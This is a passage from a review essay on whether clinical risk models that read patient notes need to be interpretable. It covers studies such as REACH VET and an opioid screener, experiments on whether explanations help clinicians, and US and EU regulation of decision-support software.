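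Privacy makes it difficult to obtain notes and to send them to a model that runs elsewhere. *Deployment of Real-time Natural Language Processing and Deep Learning Clinical Decision Support* (Afshar, Adelaine and colleagues, 2023) reports that when the University of Wisconsin's hospital connected a neural network to its record system, the longest delay was in getting approval from its cybersecurity staff. The main concern was the transfer of patient data between two companies' cloud services. A logistic regression hosted in the same place would have raised the same concern. But privacy does count against LLMs that a hospital can use only by sending notes to the company that runs them. Rao and colleagues see growing interest in models that hospitals can run themselves.

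Habit is another possible explanation. Logistic regression was also the most common method among models that used only structured data, accounting for 30% of them. Its share was slightly lower among models that used text, when it should have been higher if notes gave researchers a special reason to want an interpretable model. Researchers seem to have kept their usual method when they started to use notes, though interpretability may be one of the reasons it became the usual method.

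Simple models are also less work to install. *Complex modeling with detailed temporal predictors* compared several methods for predicting suicidal behaviour from the health records of about 3 million people. It argues for regression because regression performs nearly as well as the more complex methods and is "easier to implement as part of routine clinical practice".

### A study that chose interpretability deliberately

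Bayramli, Castro and colleagues (2022), in *Predictive structured–unstructured interactions in EHR models*, do give interpretability as a reason for their choice of methods. They studied what notes add to structured data when predicting suicide attempts, and write that they "constrained" themselves to methods that are relatively easy to interpret. They also kept the models simple, hoping they would work better in other clinical settings.

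Their program searched more than 120 million notes from Boston-area hospitals for 480 concepts related to suicide and psychiatry, and used the ConText rules to recognise negation and family history. They then trained a naive Bayes classifier and a random forest. The naive Bayes classifier scores each concept by how much more common it is among patients who attempted suicide and adds up the scores, treating each concept as independent of the others. The random forest can take combinations into account, such as a code for drug abuse in a patient whose notes mention living on the street. Adding the notes to the structured data made no significant difference to the naive Bayes classifier, but it raised the random forest's AUROC from 0.887 to about 0.90.

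The model that benefited from the notes was therefore harder to follow. Bayramli and colleagues argue that it is still interpretable because a person can look at the individual trees. But it had 30 trees and could draw on 45,808 features, so it would not meet the stricter definitions discussed earlier. They suggest that neural networks might predict better and leave them for future work.

They wanted interpretability for a scientific purpose. They were trying to learn which facts in the notes interact with which codes, and a neural network would have made those interactions harder to see. This purpose is separate from giving doctors an explanation they can use at the bedside.

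Readable features also let outsiders question the results. One concept from the notes was "vacuuming", which Bayramli and colleagues interpret as slang for taking hallucinogenic mushrooms. It appeared for 231 patients who had attempted suicide and 1,546 patients in an equally large group who had not. In the second group, it tended to occur with mammograms and annual check-ups. Many of these notes may have been referring to housework. Readers could not have noticed this possibility if the features had been 768 unnamed numbers instead of concepts.

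### What hospitals run

Published studies are a poor guide to what hospitals use. Of the 226 systems in the cancer review, 224 had been used only in research, one had been piloted in clinical practice, and one had just entered routine use.

REACH VET, one of the best-documented risk models in routine care, does not use clinical notes. The US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) introduced it across its health system in 2017 to find patients at high risk of suicide. *Enhancing personalized suicide risk prediction for VA patients* describes the original model as a logistic regression with fixed weights that used structured data such as diagnoses and use of services. REACH VET runs every month and flags the 0.1% of patients with the highest predicted risk at each facility. *Retraining the veterans health administration's REACH VET suicide risk prediction model* reports that this came to about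 6,800 people a month in 2021. A coordinator passes each name to a clinician, who reviews the patient's care and contacts them.

The VA had first built a regression with 381 variables and then reduced it to 61. McCarthy, a VA official, explains in the slides *Clinically Based Suicide Prevention* that the reduction was meant to make real-time computation easier, limit overfitting (learning chance patterns in past data) and deal with overlapping variables. McCarthy does not list interpretability as a reason. The developers selected the variables with an elastic net, which combines the L1 and L2 penalties.

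McCarthy and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluation of the Recovery Engagement and Coordination for Health–Veterans Enhanced Treatment*, estimated the programme's effect after allowing for differences between periods and groups of patients. In the six months after the model flagged them, patients were 5% less likely to have a documented suicide attempt, and the share with a new safety plan rose by 8 percentage points. Patients also missed fewer appointments and had fewer psychiatric admissions. The evaluation found no significant effect on deaths, from suicide or other causes, and according to McCarthy's slides, neither did a follow-up analysis.

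*Evaluating the accuracy of the Veterans Health Administration's REACH VET* found that the model did not flag 98.1% of the patients who died by suicide. Much of this is because it flags only about one patient in 1,000. Choosing that many patients at random would include about 0.1% of the deaths, so the model's 1.9% is about 19 times what chance would give. Still, a programme that reaches so few of the people who will die by suicide can have only a small effect on the total number of suicides.

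In June 2025 the VA replaced the model, a regression with 61 predictors, with REACH VET 2.0. Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *Predictive analytics to direct clinical attention to complex patients* describes a version with 650 predictors that uses "advanced ensemble methods", which combine the predictions of several models. The laboratory reports that the new version identifies cases better and performs equitably across demographic groups. The VA was evidently willing to accept a model that is much harder to follow.

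People outside the VA could still argue about the model's predictors. *Congress Pushes VA to Expand Use of AI to Flag Suicide Risk* (2025) reports that the new version adds military sexual trauma and intimate partner violence as risk factors and drops race and ethnicity in response to concerns about bias. Such objections require a list of the predictors, which a developer can publish even if nobody can follow how the model combines them. For a transformer that reads whole notes, such a list would reveal very little, because any word might affect the prediction.

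The VA does analyse notes elsewhere. Its 2024 inventory of AI projects includes a tool that searches the notes of patients in specialist care for post-traumatic stress disorder for signs of suicidal thoughts (Government Executive, 2025). That tool finds signs a clinician has already written down. The original REACH VET model, which estimates future risk, did not use the notes, even though Seinen and colleagues found that adding text to structured data raised the AUROC on average.

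### A neural network at the bedside

The University of Wisconsin's hospital did adopt a note-based neural network for routine care. It screens inpatients for opioid misuse, which is closer to diagnosis than to predicting a future event. The cTAKES program described earlier converts the notes into medical concepts. A convolutional neural network with 12.5 million parameters then applies small filters along the sequence of concepts to detect patterns, and calculates a probability of misuse. Afshar and colleagues say that the network outperformed a rule-based approach and other machine learning methods in earlier work.

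When the probability is above 5%, a clinician who opens the patient's record sees an alert recommending a consultation with the addiction service. *Outcomes and Cost-Effectiveness of an EHR-Embedded AI Screener for Identifying Hospitalized Adults* (Afshar, Resnik and colleagues, 2024) compared eight months with the screener in 2023 to the same months of 2021 and 2022, when clinicians requested consultations on their own initiative. Consultations rose from 1.35% of hospital stays to 1.51%. This met the study's goal of showing that the screener was no worse than the earlier practice, but the increase was not statistically significant after adjustment for differences between the patients.

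The Wisconsin system produced 4,328 alerts for only 157 hospital stays, and clinicians dismissed 90.6% of them without giving a reason. It is impossible to tell whether they distrusted a score they could not inspect, already knew about the patient's opioid use, or were busy. By comparison, VA clinicians had reviewed the care of 99% of the patients flagged by REACH VET by September 2021. The two systems use different models, but they also deliver results differently. A VA coordinator follows up on each flagged patient, while the Wisconsin alert is a message that a clinician can close.

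Among patients who saw the addiction service, 30-day readmissions fell from 13.7% to 7.9%, which Afshar and colleagues estimate as about 16 fewer readmissions. The screener can have directly prevented at most about five of these, because only 34 of the 267 consultations in 2023 came through its alert, and about five of those 34 patients would have been readmitted at the earlier rate. The alerts could account for the rest only if they also prompted or improved consultations that clinicians ordered in other ways. The readmission rate among all adult inpatients did not change.

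The financial results also need careful interpretation. The University of Wisconsin School of Medicine and Public Health's *AI screening tool helps refer patients for opioid use disorder treatment* reports savings of $108,800. That is the 16 readmissions avoided multiplied by $6,801, the amount the hospital spent to avoid each one, so it is close to the cost of running the screener for eight months. At the average of $16,300 per readmission that Afshar and colleagues cite, avoiding 16 would be worth about $261,000. Setting up the system cost $355,700.

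Most of the set-up money went on staff who built the model into the record system and on storage and computing. A logistic regression using the same notes would have needed much of the same work, because the hospital would still have had to export each note within minutes, extract the concepts and send a result to the clinician's screen. A hospital can avoid this expense by using structured data instead of notes, with either kind of model. *Artificial intelligence for alcohol, opioid, and cannabis use disorders screening and management* found that only well-resourced institutions had so far successfully implemented AI tools for substance use.

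## What do clinicians and patients want from a risk model?

Clinicians generally say they want explanations from a risk model, and they rate readable ones highly. These preferences do not show that explanations lead clinicians to trust a model more, use it more or make better decisions. Experiments on whether explanations improve decisions have had mixed results, and an explanation can make people more likely to follow a wrong prediction. Members of the public have given conflicting answers when asked to choose between accuracy and explanation.

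Arguments for explanation often merge claims about what clinicians should do, what they actually do, and what benefits patients. *Better Discrimination, Unchanged Practice*, a review of risk models in cardiac surgery, argues that explanations matter for adoption because a surgeon cannot reasonably act on an estimate that nobody can question. That is a claim about what surgeons should do. Finding out whether surgeons ignore unexplained estimates, and whether explaining the estimates would benefit patients, requires experiments.

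### What clinicians ask for

In an early study, *What Clinicians Want*, Tonekaboni, Joshi and colleagues (2019) interviewed 10 clinicians at a children's hospital in Toronto about imaginary prediction tools. They asked intensive care staff to imagine an alarm for an imminent cardiac arrest in a patient they had not been worried about, and emergency staff to imagine a high-risk score for a patient who seemed well.

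The clinicians wanted to know which variables had produced the prediction so they could compare it with their own judgement, especially when the two disagreed. They also wanted to know how certain the model was and what information it lacked, such as part of the patient's history. They would accept a less accurate model if they understood why it fell short. Many of their reasons were social, because they expected to have to justify their decisions to patients and colleagues. Tonekaboni and colleagues add that an explanation should lead to a few steps the clinician can take.

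The nurse with the call list can check "two falls this month, lives alone" against the chart and use it to decide what to ask about on the telephone. "High risk" alone gives her nothing to check. It would also help her to know that the model had no access to the general practitioner's letters.

These 10 people already knew about machine learning and had never used the tools they were discussing. They also said they would keep using a model only if it repeatedly proved right about their own patients. Five of the cardiovascular staff interviewed for *Prescribing a dose of transparency* similarly said that trust develops slowly through continued use, which explanations can support but not replace. The staff liked having a chart of how much each factor contributed as a quick overview, and eight wanted to combine different types of explanation, for example by adding one that shows how the risk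 would change if the patient's values were different.

In a survey of 170 physicians by Diprose and colleagues, 88% preferred explainable to unexplainable AI. Van der Veer, Riste and colleagues (2021) point out in *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making* that the survey did not ask the physicians to give up any accuracy in return. Nearly anyone would prefer an explainable model if it were just as accurate.

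### Which explanations they prefer

Hou and Wang (2025), in *Explainable AI for Clinical Outcome Prediction*, studied explanations of a model that reads clinical notes. They fine-tuned a version of BERT to predict from intensive care admission notes which patients would die in hospital. They then showed 32 clinicians in the United States, most of them nurses, four types of explanation:

- highlighted words chosen by LIME, a method that changes or removes words and records how the prediction moves
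- highlighted words that had large attention weights in the model
- three similar past patients who had the outcome that the model predicted
- reasons for and against the prediction, written by GPT-4.

Fifteen clinicians liked the written reasons best, 12 preferred LIME, and none ranked the attention highlights first. Twenty-one complained that the highlights marked irrelevant words, including "of" and "with".

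The most popular explanation was GPT-4's justification of the BERT model's prediction, written from the note and the outcome without access to the BERT model's calculation. If the BERT model had predicted death because of a quirk in the hospital's note template, GPT-4 could still have written a sensible paragraph about the patient's heart failure. Hou and Wang also screened the examples beforehand for obviously wrong or irrelevant content, so the clinicians did not see how bad such explanations can get.

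Clinicians' ratings also depend on whether an explanation uses the concepts they work with. *CHiRPE* (Fong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trained BERT models on interview transcripts to identify young people at high risk of psychosis, and asked 28 clinical experts to rate several explanations from 1 to 5. A bar chart of individual words scored 2.18. A bar chart of symptoms, made by averaging the same word-level values within each part of the interview, scored 3.71, and adding a written summary raised this to 4.32.

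A logistic regression over word counts, one of the most common interpretable models, is explained by a list of weighted words, which is close to the format these experts liked least. A model that adds up extracted facts, such as falls and living alone, would give them something closer to the symptom chart, but so would a neural network with a good summary attached.

### Do explanations raise trust?

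Hou and Wang asked their participants whether each type of explanation increased their confidence, broadened their perspective or increased their trust. Trust was the hardest to raise. The written reasons and the similar patients raised it most, even though similar patients were the type of explanation clinicians least wanted to use in practice. Hou and Wang suggest that clinicians find past cases persuasive because they rely on such cases in their own reasoning.

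People's stated trust may not match their behaviour. In a thesis on predictions of whether patients with COVID-19 needed a hospital bed, Orlowska found that clinicians went along with the explained predictions 86% of the time, although only half of the predictions were correct. Clinicians can therefore accept many errors even when predictions are explained. The thesis compares three types of explanation only with one another, so it doesn't show whether clinicians would have been more sceptical of predictions without explanations.

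The opposite happened in a very small test with clinical notes. In *Early Risk Prediction with Temporally and Contextually Grounded Clinical Language Processing* (2025), a senior endocrinologist judged patients' risk from their last two notes, read a language model's explanations of the same notes, and judged the risk again. The judgement never changed. The paper takes this as a sign that the explanations are not unduly persuasive, but they may have contained nothing new to an expert. Some sounded plausible but overemphasized weak or irrelevant signals.

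### Do explanations improve decisions?

To measure what an explanation adds, researchers have to compare people who see only a prediction with people who see the same prediction and an explanation. Most experiments close to this design have asked people to make a diagnosis from medical images rather than predict a future event from clinical notes.

*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested whether explanations help clinicians notice a bad model. Hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states read descriptions of nine patients with acute respiratory failure and judged whether each had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. The Hospitalist, a magazine for hospital doctors, reports that 226 clinicians saw predictions with explanations and 231 saw predictions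 alone. Some predictions came from models the researchers had deliberately biased.

The clinicians were 4.4 percentage points more accurate with the ordinary model and its explanations than without help. Part of that gain must come from the predictions themselves. The biased predictions lowered accuracy by 11.3 points, and a summary of the trial (2023) reports that the explanations did not undo this loss. This is strong evidence against the idea that clinicians will spot a faulty model once they can see an explanation. However, these explanations highlighted parts of an image, which shows which area affected the prediction but not why. A phrase from a note might be easier to judge.

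Image highlights did little to improve surgeons' accuracy, even when the model had not been deliberately biased. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. They were right 82.5% of the time on their own, 87.7% with the model's prediction, and 88.5% with both the prediction and highlights. The gain from adding highlights was not statistically significant. This was one of only eight studies (15.7%) that the review rated as having a low risk of bias.

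*Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compared predictions shown alone with predictions accompanied by one of three types of explanation. In the first experiment, 623 members of the public each classified 12 photographs as melanoma or a harmless mole. The model classified 10 of the 12 correctly. The table shows the change in participants' accuracy, in percentage points, after they saw the model's answer.

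| What participants saw | Model right | Model wrong | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction and confidence only | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| With a heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| With similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| With reasons written by an LLM | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

The written reasons did the most good when the model was right and the most harm when it was wrong. They were better overall because the model was usually right. Compared with the bare prediction, they added 4.8 points when the model was right and subtracted 6.5 when it was wrong. If people responded in the same way to a less accurate model, the advantage would disappear once it was right less than about 58% of the time. The reasons seem to have made people more willing to follow the model without making them better at judging it.

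The second experiment asked 153 primary care physicians to do a harder task, naming the skin disease in a photograph. Without help, their first answer was right only 11.5% of the time. The prediction alone raised this by 25.8 points and the LLM's reasons raised it by 17.7, but the difference between the two gains could be due to chance. Wrong predictions hardly affected the physicians' accuracy. Xu and colleagues attribute this to the physicians' expertise, but accuracy that starts at 11.5% cannot fall far. Better evidence for their explanation is that medical students relied on the model more than the physicians did on the same task.

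The LLM's reasons did help physicians in one way, by making their confidence a better guide to whether they were right. But when physicians saw the model's answer before making their own diagnosis, more of them were right only when the model was right. This increase was largest, at 19 points, among those who read the LLM's reasons. A hospital could reduce this dependence on the model, whatever its type, by asking clinicians for their own judgement first.

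Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) report the most favourable result for explanations in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*. They randomly assigned 101 US radiologists to diagnose 20 cases, each with a scan and a short description, either alone or with one of three kinds of advice from GPT-4. Radiologists who read a step-by-step argument for the diagnosis were 12.2 points more accurate than those who worked alone, and 7.2 points more accurate than those who got a diagnosis with little or no explanation. A list of five possible diagnoses, each with a short justification, brought no clear improvement.

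The step-by-step advice was also correct more often, in 16 of the 20 cases instead of 15, because asking GPT-4 to explain itself changed its answers. That extra correct case could account for up to 5 of the 7.2 points if every radiologist followed the advice on it. The difference was also no longer significant at the 5% level after Spitzer and colleagues adjusted for the radiologists' experience and other characteristics.

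It is hard to say how far this applies to risk scores from notes. A radiologist who doubts a diagnosis can look at the scan again, but if a model gives the woman who lives alone an 18% risk of readmission, no one can tell from her chart that the figure should have been 30%. Even her return to hospital would not prove it wrong. An explanation is therefore unlikely to help a nurse judge whether the model has weighed the facts properly, but it could help the nurse catch a factual error, such as the model counting chest pain that the woman had denied.

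### What patients and the public choose

In 2019, van der Veer and colleagues studied two citizens' juries in Manchester and Coventry, each with 18 members chosen to resemble the population of England. The jurors spent five days hearing expert witnesses and discussing whether AI systems should explain their decisions even if that made them less accurate. They then chose between three systems in four situations. System A was less accurate than a human expert but fully explained its decisions. System B was as accurate as the expert and gave a partial explanation. System C was more accurate than the expert but gave no explanation.

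| Situation | Votes for A | Votes for B | Votes for C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosing a stroke | 0 | 5 | 31 |
| Matching donated kidneys to patients | 1 | 2 | 33 |
| Selecting job applicants | 7 | 20 | 9 |
| Criminal justice | 15 | 13 | 8 |

In the medical situations, jurors said that accuracy would save lives and avoid wasting kidneys. One compared a kidney match to winning the lottery, where nobody needs to know what order the balls came out in. In the other two situations, most jurors gave up accuracy for explanation, so they did not oppose explanation in general.

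A Danish survey seems to contradict them. In *Population Preferences for Performance and Explainability of Artificial Intelligence in Health Care*, Ploug, Sundby and colleagues (2021) asked 1,027 adults to choose repeatedly between imaginary hospital systems that differed in six features, and estimated from their choices how much each feature mattered. A physician's responsibility for the final decision mattered most, with 46.8% of the total weight, followed by explanation at 27.3%, testing for discrimination at 14.8% and performance at only 6.6%.

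According to the estimates, the average respondent would choose a system that is as explainable as a physician's decision but only performs as well as a physician over an otherwise identical system that performs significantly better but offers no explanation. Being as explainable as a physician's decision adds 1.106 to a system's appeal, and offering no explanation subtracts 0.836. Performing significantly better than a physician adds 0.267, and performing equally well subtracts 0.319. The explained system therefore scores 0.787, and the unexplained one scores −0.569.

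Ploug and colleagues did not offer any system that performed worse than a physician, and they acknowledge that doing so would probably have given performance more weight. This explains only part of the conflict, because the jurors could choose System B, which matched human experts and gave a partial explanation, and in the medical situations nearly all of them chose a more accurate system instead. The jurors had spent days considering what errors would mean for patients with strokes or kidney failure, whereas the Danish respondents compared short phrases such as "somewhat better". The Danish respondents could also choose a system that explained its decisions as well as a physician would, while System B's explanation was only partial.

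Neither study covered a model that predicts readmission or suicide. The jurors valued explanations most where people could act on them, such as by improving a job application. Some jurors who voted for System B in the stroke case thought an explanation might help patients avoid another stroke. A patient who learns that her falls put her on a call list could try to prevent more falls, or correct the record if it is wrong. She therefore has more use for an explanation than someone waiting for a kidney match, though it is unknown whether she would accept a less accurate list to get one.

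Physicians may care more about explanations than patients do because they have to answer for the decision. Van der Veer and colleagues suggest this as one reason their jurors and the surveyed physicians differed, and note that patients are already used to trusting someone else's judgement. The jurors did ask who would be responsible if an automated diagnosis was wrong.

### The comparison with drugs and tests

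Psychiatrists prescribe lithium for bipolar disorder even though how it works isn't settled, and few doctors could describe the chemistry of every blood test they order. If clinicians accept these without a full explanation, why should they need one for a risk model's predictions?

Doctors can use lithium with confidence because trials have compared patients who took it with patients who did not. The comparison with lithium therefore supports using models that have passed similar tests, whether or not anyone can follow their calculations. *From Algorithm to Bedside*, a guide for clinicians, takes much the same approach, listing seven questions to ask about an AI tool, none of which is about how the model works. They include what decision the tool changes, whether the developers studied similar patients, what happens when it is wrong and who is accountable. But few models that read notes could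 do well on all seven, given how few of the systems in Kayira and colleagues' review had been used outside research.

Clinicians also have to combine a risk score with what they already know, so they need to know what went into it. Suppose the nurse learns by telephone that the woman has become frail. If the 18% already reflects frailty, the nurse should leave it unchanged, and if not, she should treat the risk as higher. She can check the card if the 18% came from a points score, but if it came from a transformer that reads the whole note, she has to guess whether frailty was included.

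A drug also has the same composition in every hospital, while the records a model depends on can change without warning. *Should AI models be explainable to clinicians?* describes a model of deaths in intensive care in which a visit from a priest strongly predicted that the patient would soon die. If the hospital changed its arrangements for religious visits, the predictions could go wrong. The article compares monitoring such models to monitoring drugs for side effects, and argues that clinicians should have a central role in it. An explanation can be useful for this monitoring even if it never improves a decision at the bedside, because the people checking the model have time to investigate why a priest's visit is a predictor.

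## What do regulators require?

None of the main laws in the United States, the European Union or the United Kingdom requires a clinical risk model to be interpretable. These laws mostly require information about the model, such as which patients the developer trained it on and how well it performed. In some situations they also entitle a patient to an explanation of a decision. US law comes closest to rewarding interpretability, because decision-support software can avoid regulation as a medical device if clinicians can review the basis for its recommendations. Complex models can also qualify, but their developers have more to explain.

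### The US exemption for software that clinicians can check

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices in the United States, including some software. In 2016 Congress added section 520(o)(1)(E) to the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, which exempts decision-support software that meets four criteria:

- It does not analyse medical images, signals from laboratory tests, or signals and patterns from equipment such as heart monitors.
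- It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a patient's symptoms or a clinical guideline.
- It supports or provides recommendations to a health professional about preventing, diagnosing or treating a disease or condition.
- It is intended to let the professional independently review the basis for the recommendations, and so not rely primarily on them.

The requirement for independent review concerns the basis for a recommendation and does not mention any type of model. *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) gives the FDA's current interpretation. The FDA issued this guidance on 6 January and reissued it with a minor correction on 29 January. The guidance is not binding, and developers may satisfy the statute in other ways.

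To allow independent review, the FDA recommends that developers state the software's purpose, its intended users and patients, and the inputs it needs. They should also describe in plain language how they built and tested the algorithm, and the output should flag missing or unexpected patient data. The FDA wants this background "regardless of the complexity of the software", and lists "AI/ML techniques" as an example of a general approach that a developer might summarise. It also says that clinicians will understand a recommendation better if they can see how the logic was applied to their patient.

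One of the FDA's examples of software that fails is a program that suggests follow-up options after a mammogram. Its developer trained it on 100,000 cases from 10 clinical sites and clearly identified the intended users and patients. But the developer did not adequately disclose which information the program takes from the record, whether the training and test data were independent, or which key variables influenced the recommendations. The FDA does not object to the algorithm's complexity.

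Asked about large language models at the FDA's public briefing on the guidance in March 2026, FDA official Aneesh Deoras said that software using one may meet the criterion if it sufficiently enables a professional to review the basis for its recommendations (transcript in FDA, *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance*, 2026).

### Risk scores and urgent alerts

The FDA interprets "supporting or providing recommendations" as giving a professional options to consider, so software that gives one specific output does not qualify. Its 2022 guidance treated a risk score for a specific condition as such an output. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) reports that critics, including the current chairman of the Senate health committee, thought the 2022 approach imposed conditions with no clear basis in the statute.

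The 2026 guidance keeps the interpretation, but the FDA does not intend to enforce the device requirements if only one output is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other three criteria. Deoras confirmed that this covers single risk scores. Such a score is still legally a device, so its developer depends on an enforcement policy that the FDA could withdraw without a change in the statute.

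The policy does not cover predictions that clinicians must act on too quickly to review. The table shows how the FDA treats several examples.

| What the software predicts or detects | FDA's approach |
|---|---|
| Future cardiovascular events, from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test | Does not intend to enforce device requirements |
| A cardiovascular event in the next 24 hours, from the same information | Regulates as a device |
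| Death or complications within 90 days or a year of a lung transplant | Does not intend to enforce device requirements |
| Death during surgery or in hospital, from near real-time measurements, to guide immediate action | Regulates as a device |
| Hospitalisation for heart failure, from data such as daily heart rate | Regulates as a device |
| Sepsis or stroke, with an alarm | Regulates as a device |

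The FDA is concerned about automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a computer's suggestion. It says this bias increases when people have no time to consider other information. The time available matters more than how far ahead a score predicts or which ward uses it. Deoras said that some predictions of harm within 24 hours could still meet the criterion, and that using a score in intensive care does not by itself make it a regulated device.

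A program that informs an urgent decision is not exempt from being a device just because its calculation is simple. In another of the FDA's examples, a program applies a scoring algorithm to a radiologist's report on a suspected stroke and indicates whether to start a particular drug. That program is a device, even if a doctor could work out the score on paper.

### A points score and a transformer under the exemption

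Suppose one company sells the points score described earlier, based on falls, living alone and chest pain, and another sells a transformer fine-tuned on whole discharge summaries. Both estimate the risk of readmission within 30 days, and nurses use them to decide which patients to call. The guidance has no example like this, but its reasoning suggests the following results.

| Criterion | Points score | Fine-tuned transformer |
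|---|---|---|
| No images or signals | Meets it | Meets it if the model uses only text |
| Medical information | Meets it | Probably meets it |
| Options, not one specific output | Fails, but the enforcement policy may apply | Fails, but the enforcement policy may apply |
| Independent review | Meets it with adequate documentation | Uncertain |

The points score can meet the criterion on medical information more easily than the transformer. The FDA counts discharge summaries as medical information, but it also expects well-understood and accepted sources to support an input's relevance to patient care. The developer of the points score can look for published evidence on each of the three facts it uses. The transformer may rely on any phrase in the summary, including a mention of a priest's visit or wording peculiar to the hospital's template. The guidance does not make clear whether the transformer's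 developer must justify using the summary as a whole or the phrases that affect the prediction.

The bigger difference is in independent review. The company with the points score can print the entire calculation, so a nurse can see that the woman who lives alone has 5 points and a risk of 18%. The company must still disclose its data and test results, because the nurse cannot judge from the printed card whether the score works for her patients. If a program extracts the three facts from the notes, the nurse also needs to see what it found and whether any notes were missing.

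The transformer's developer can supply the same documents about data and testing, but showing which variables influenced this woman's score is much harder. The mammogram program lacked the same kind of information. The developer could add a post hoc explanation, but the guidance sets no standard for how faithful that explanation must be to the model. Usability tests might show whether nurses can review the recommendations, and the FDA may ask for such evidence, but Deoras said the agency has no specific recommendations on which tests to use. In the experiments described earlier, explanations did not help clinicians resist biased predictions, which suggests that a nurse could have all the recommended information and still follow a bad score.

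Developers can ask the FDA whether their product is a device, but they do not need its permission to rely on the exemption. A company may therefore decide that its own transformer is reviewable and sell it without the FDA examining the explanation. If the transformer does not qualify, the company must follow the device rules, which can require review before sale. Those rules allow neural networks, and many of the more than 1,000 AI-enabled devices the FDA has authorised use them to analyse images.

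### Disclosure rules for US record systems

The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC) runs a voluntary certification programme for electronic health record software. Hospitals rely on this certification to take part in some Medicare programmes. The HTI-1 rule (ONC, 2024) revised the programme's criteria for decision support.

From January 2025, the revised criteria required certified software that offered a predictive tool, such as a readmission score, to give users access to 31 "source attributes". According to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), these included the tool's developer and funder, intended patients, known risks, training data, validation process, performance and maintenance plan. Developers also had to manage the tool's risks.

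These requirements applied to both interpretable and black-box models. They would have helped a hospital learn whether a readmission model had been tested on patients like its own, but they did not require an explanation of any individual patient's score. Covington's *HHS Proposes Changes to the Health IT Certification Program* (2026) explains that the requirements covered tools supplied as part of certified software. A vendor therefore did not have to document a model that a hospital had built for itself.

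ONC has now decided to remove the source attributes, which it calls the AI "model card". Its proposed rule, HTI-5, would have eliminated 34 of the programme's 60 criteria and revised seven, and ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* describes a plan to "fully remove" the attributes. Reed Smith's *HTI-5 Proposal Signals Health IT Deregulation and FHIR-First Interoperability* reports two reasons: the requirements had no demonstrated clinical utility, and removing them fitted the White House's policy of deregulating AI. The final rule eliminates only 14 criteria, but Pennic (2026), in *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*, confirms that it still abolishes the model cards. Nonalgorithmic reports that it also removes the duty to manage risks.

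The committee that buys a hospital's risk prediction tool could use the model card to reject a model tested on patients very different from the hospital's, even if nurses never open the card. The lack of demonstrated clinical utility is therefore a weak argument against model cards if it refers only to bedside use.

The final rule takes effect on 28 December 2026, except for a few provisions that follow on 1 January 2027, according to GAO's *Department of Health and Human Services*. The disclosure requirements therefore remain in the regulations in early December. Once they end, hospitals will depend more on what they can negotiate in contracts and on what developers disclose to qualify for the FDA exemption.

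### High-risk systems under the EU's AI Act

In the European Union, most clinical risk models come under the AI Act through the rules on medical devices. The Medical Device Regulation covers software that its manufacturer intends for medical purposes such as diagnosis, prediction or prognosis of disease. Software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment is normally in class IIa or higher, so an independent organisation, called a notified body, must assess it. The AI Act classifies an AI system as high-risk if it needs this assessment and is a medical device or a safety component of one.

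Device class depends on the software's purpose and the harm it could do, so a logistic regression and a transformer sold for the same decision would usually be in the same class. A simple model may still have an advantage, because the AI Act applies only to AI systems. Its recitals exclude software that follows rules written entirely by people, which would include a points score devised by doctors. It is less clear whether the Act applies to a score whose weights come from data on past patients. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines place some uses of logistic regression outside the definition of an AI system, but a developer could not safely assume that every clinical model built this way is exempt. A model exempt from the AI Act would still have to meet the device rules.

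Article 13 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be transparent enough for the organisations using them to interpret the output and use it appropriately. Instructions must cover the system's purpose, accuracy and foreseeable risks and, where appropriate, its performance for particular groups. Under Article 14, people overseeing the system must be able to understand its limits, stay alert to automation bias, interpret its output correctly and override it. Developers must also keep technical documentation, including the system's general logic and main design choices.

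These provisions could support a demand for interpretable models, since Article 13 applies to how developers design a system as well as to what they write about it. But the instructions must describe a system's ability to explain its output only "where applicable", which would make little sense if every high-risk system had to have that ability. Interpreting an output also differs from following the calculation behind it. A nurse who knows that a risk estimate of 18% is well calibrated for patients like hers can interpret it without knowing how a transformer produced it.

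The Digital Omnibus, which amended the Act in July 2026, postponed the duties for high-risk systems. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems classed as high-risk under Annex III, the Act's list of sensitive uses, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products, including medical devices. Annex III includes emergency patient triage, so some hospital software may have to comply by the earlier date. In December 2025 the Commission also proposed that most of the high-risk duties should no longer apply directly to medical devices.

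Article 86 gives people a right to a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role in a decision, and of the decision's main elements, if the decision significantly affects them in a way they consider harmful. The right covers most systems listed in Annex III, but not those that are high-risk only because they are medical devices. A patient assessed by an emergency triage system could therefore have a claim under Article 86, but a patient assessed by a readmission model would not.

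### Explaining automated decisions to patients

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) can give patients a right to an explanation whether or not the software is a medical device. Article 22 restricts decisions made solely by automated means if they have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. When an organisation makes such a decision, Article 15(1)(h) entitles the person to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

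The Court of Justice of the European Union interpreted that phrase in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), decided on 27 February 2025. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment. The Court held that the customer was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually used to turn personal data into the result. Telling the customer how different data would have changed the result might be enough, but a complex formula or a detailed description of every step would not. If a company claims that the information is a trade secret, it must give that information to the court or data-protection authority, which decides how much the customer may see.

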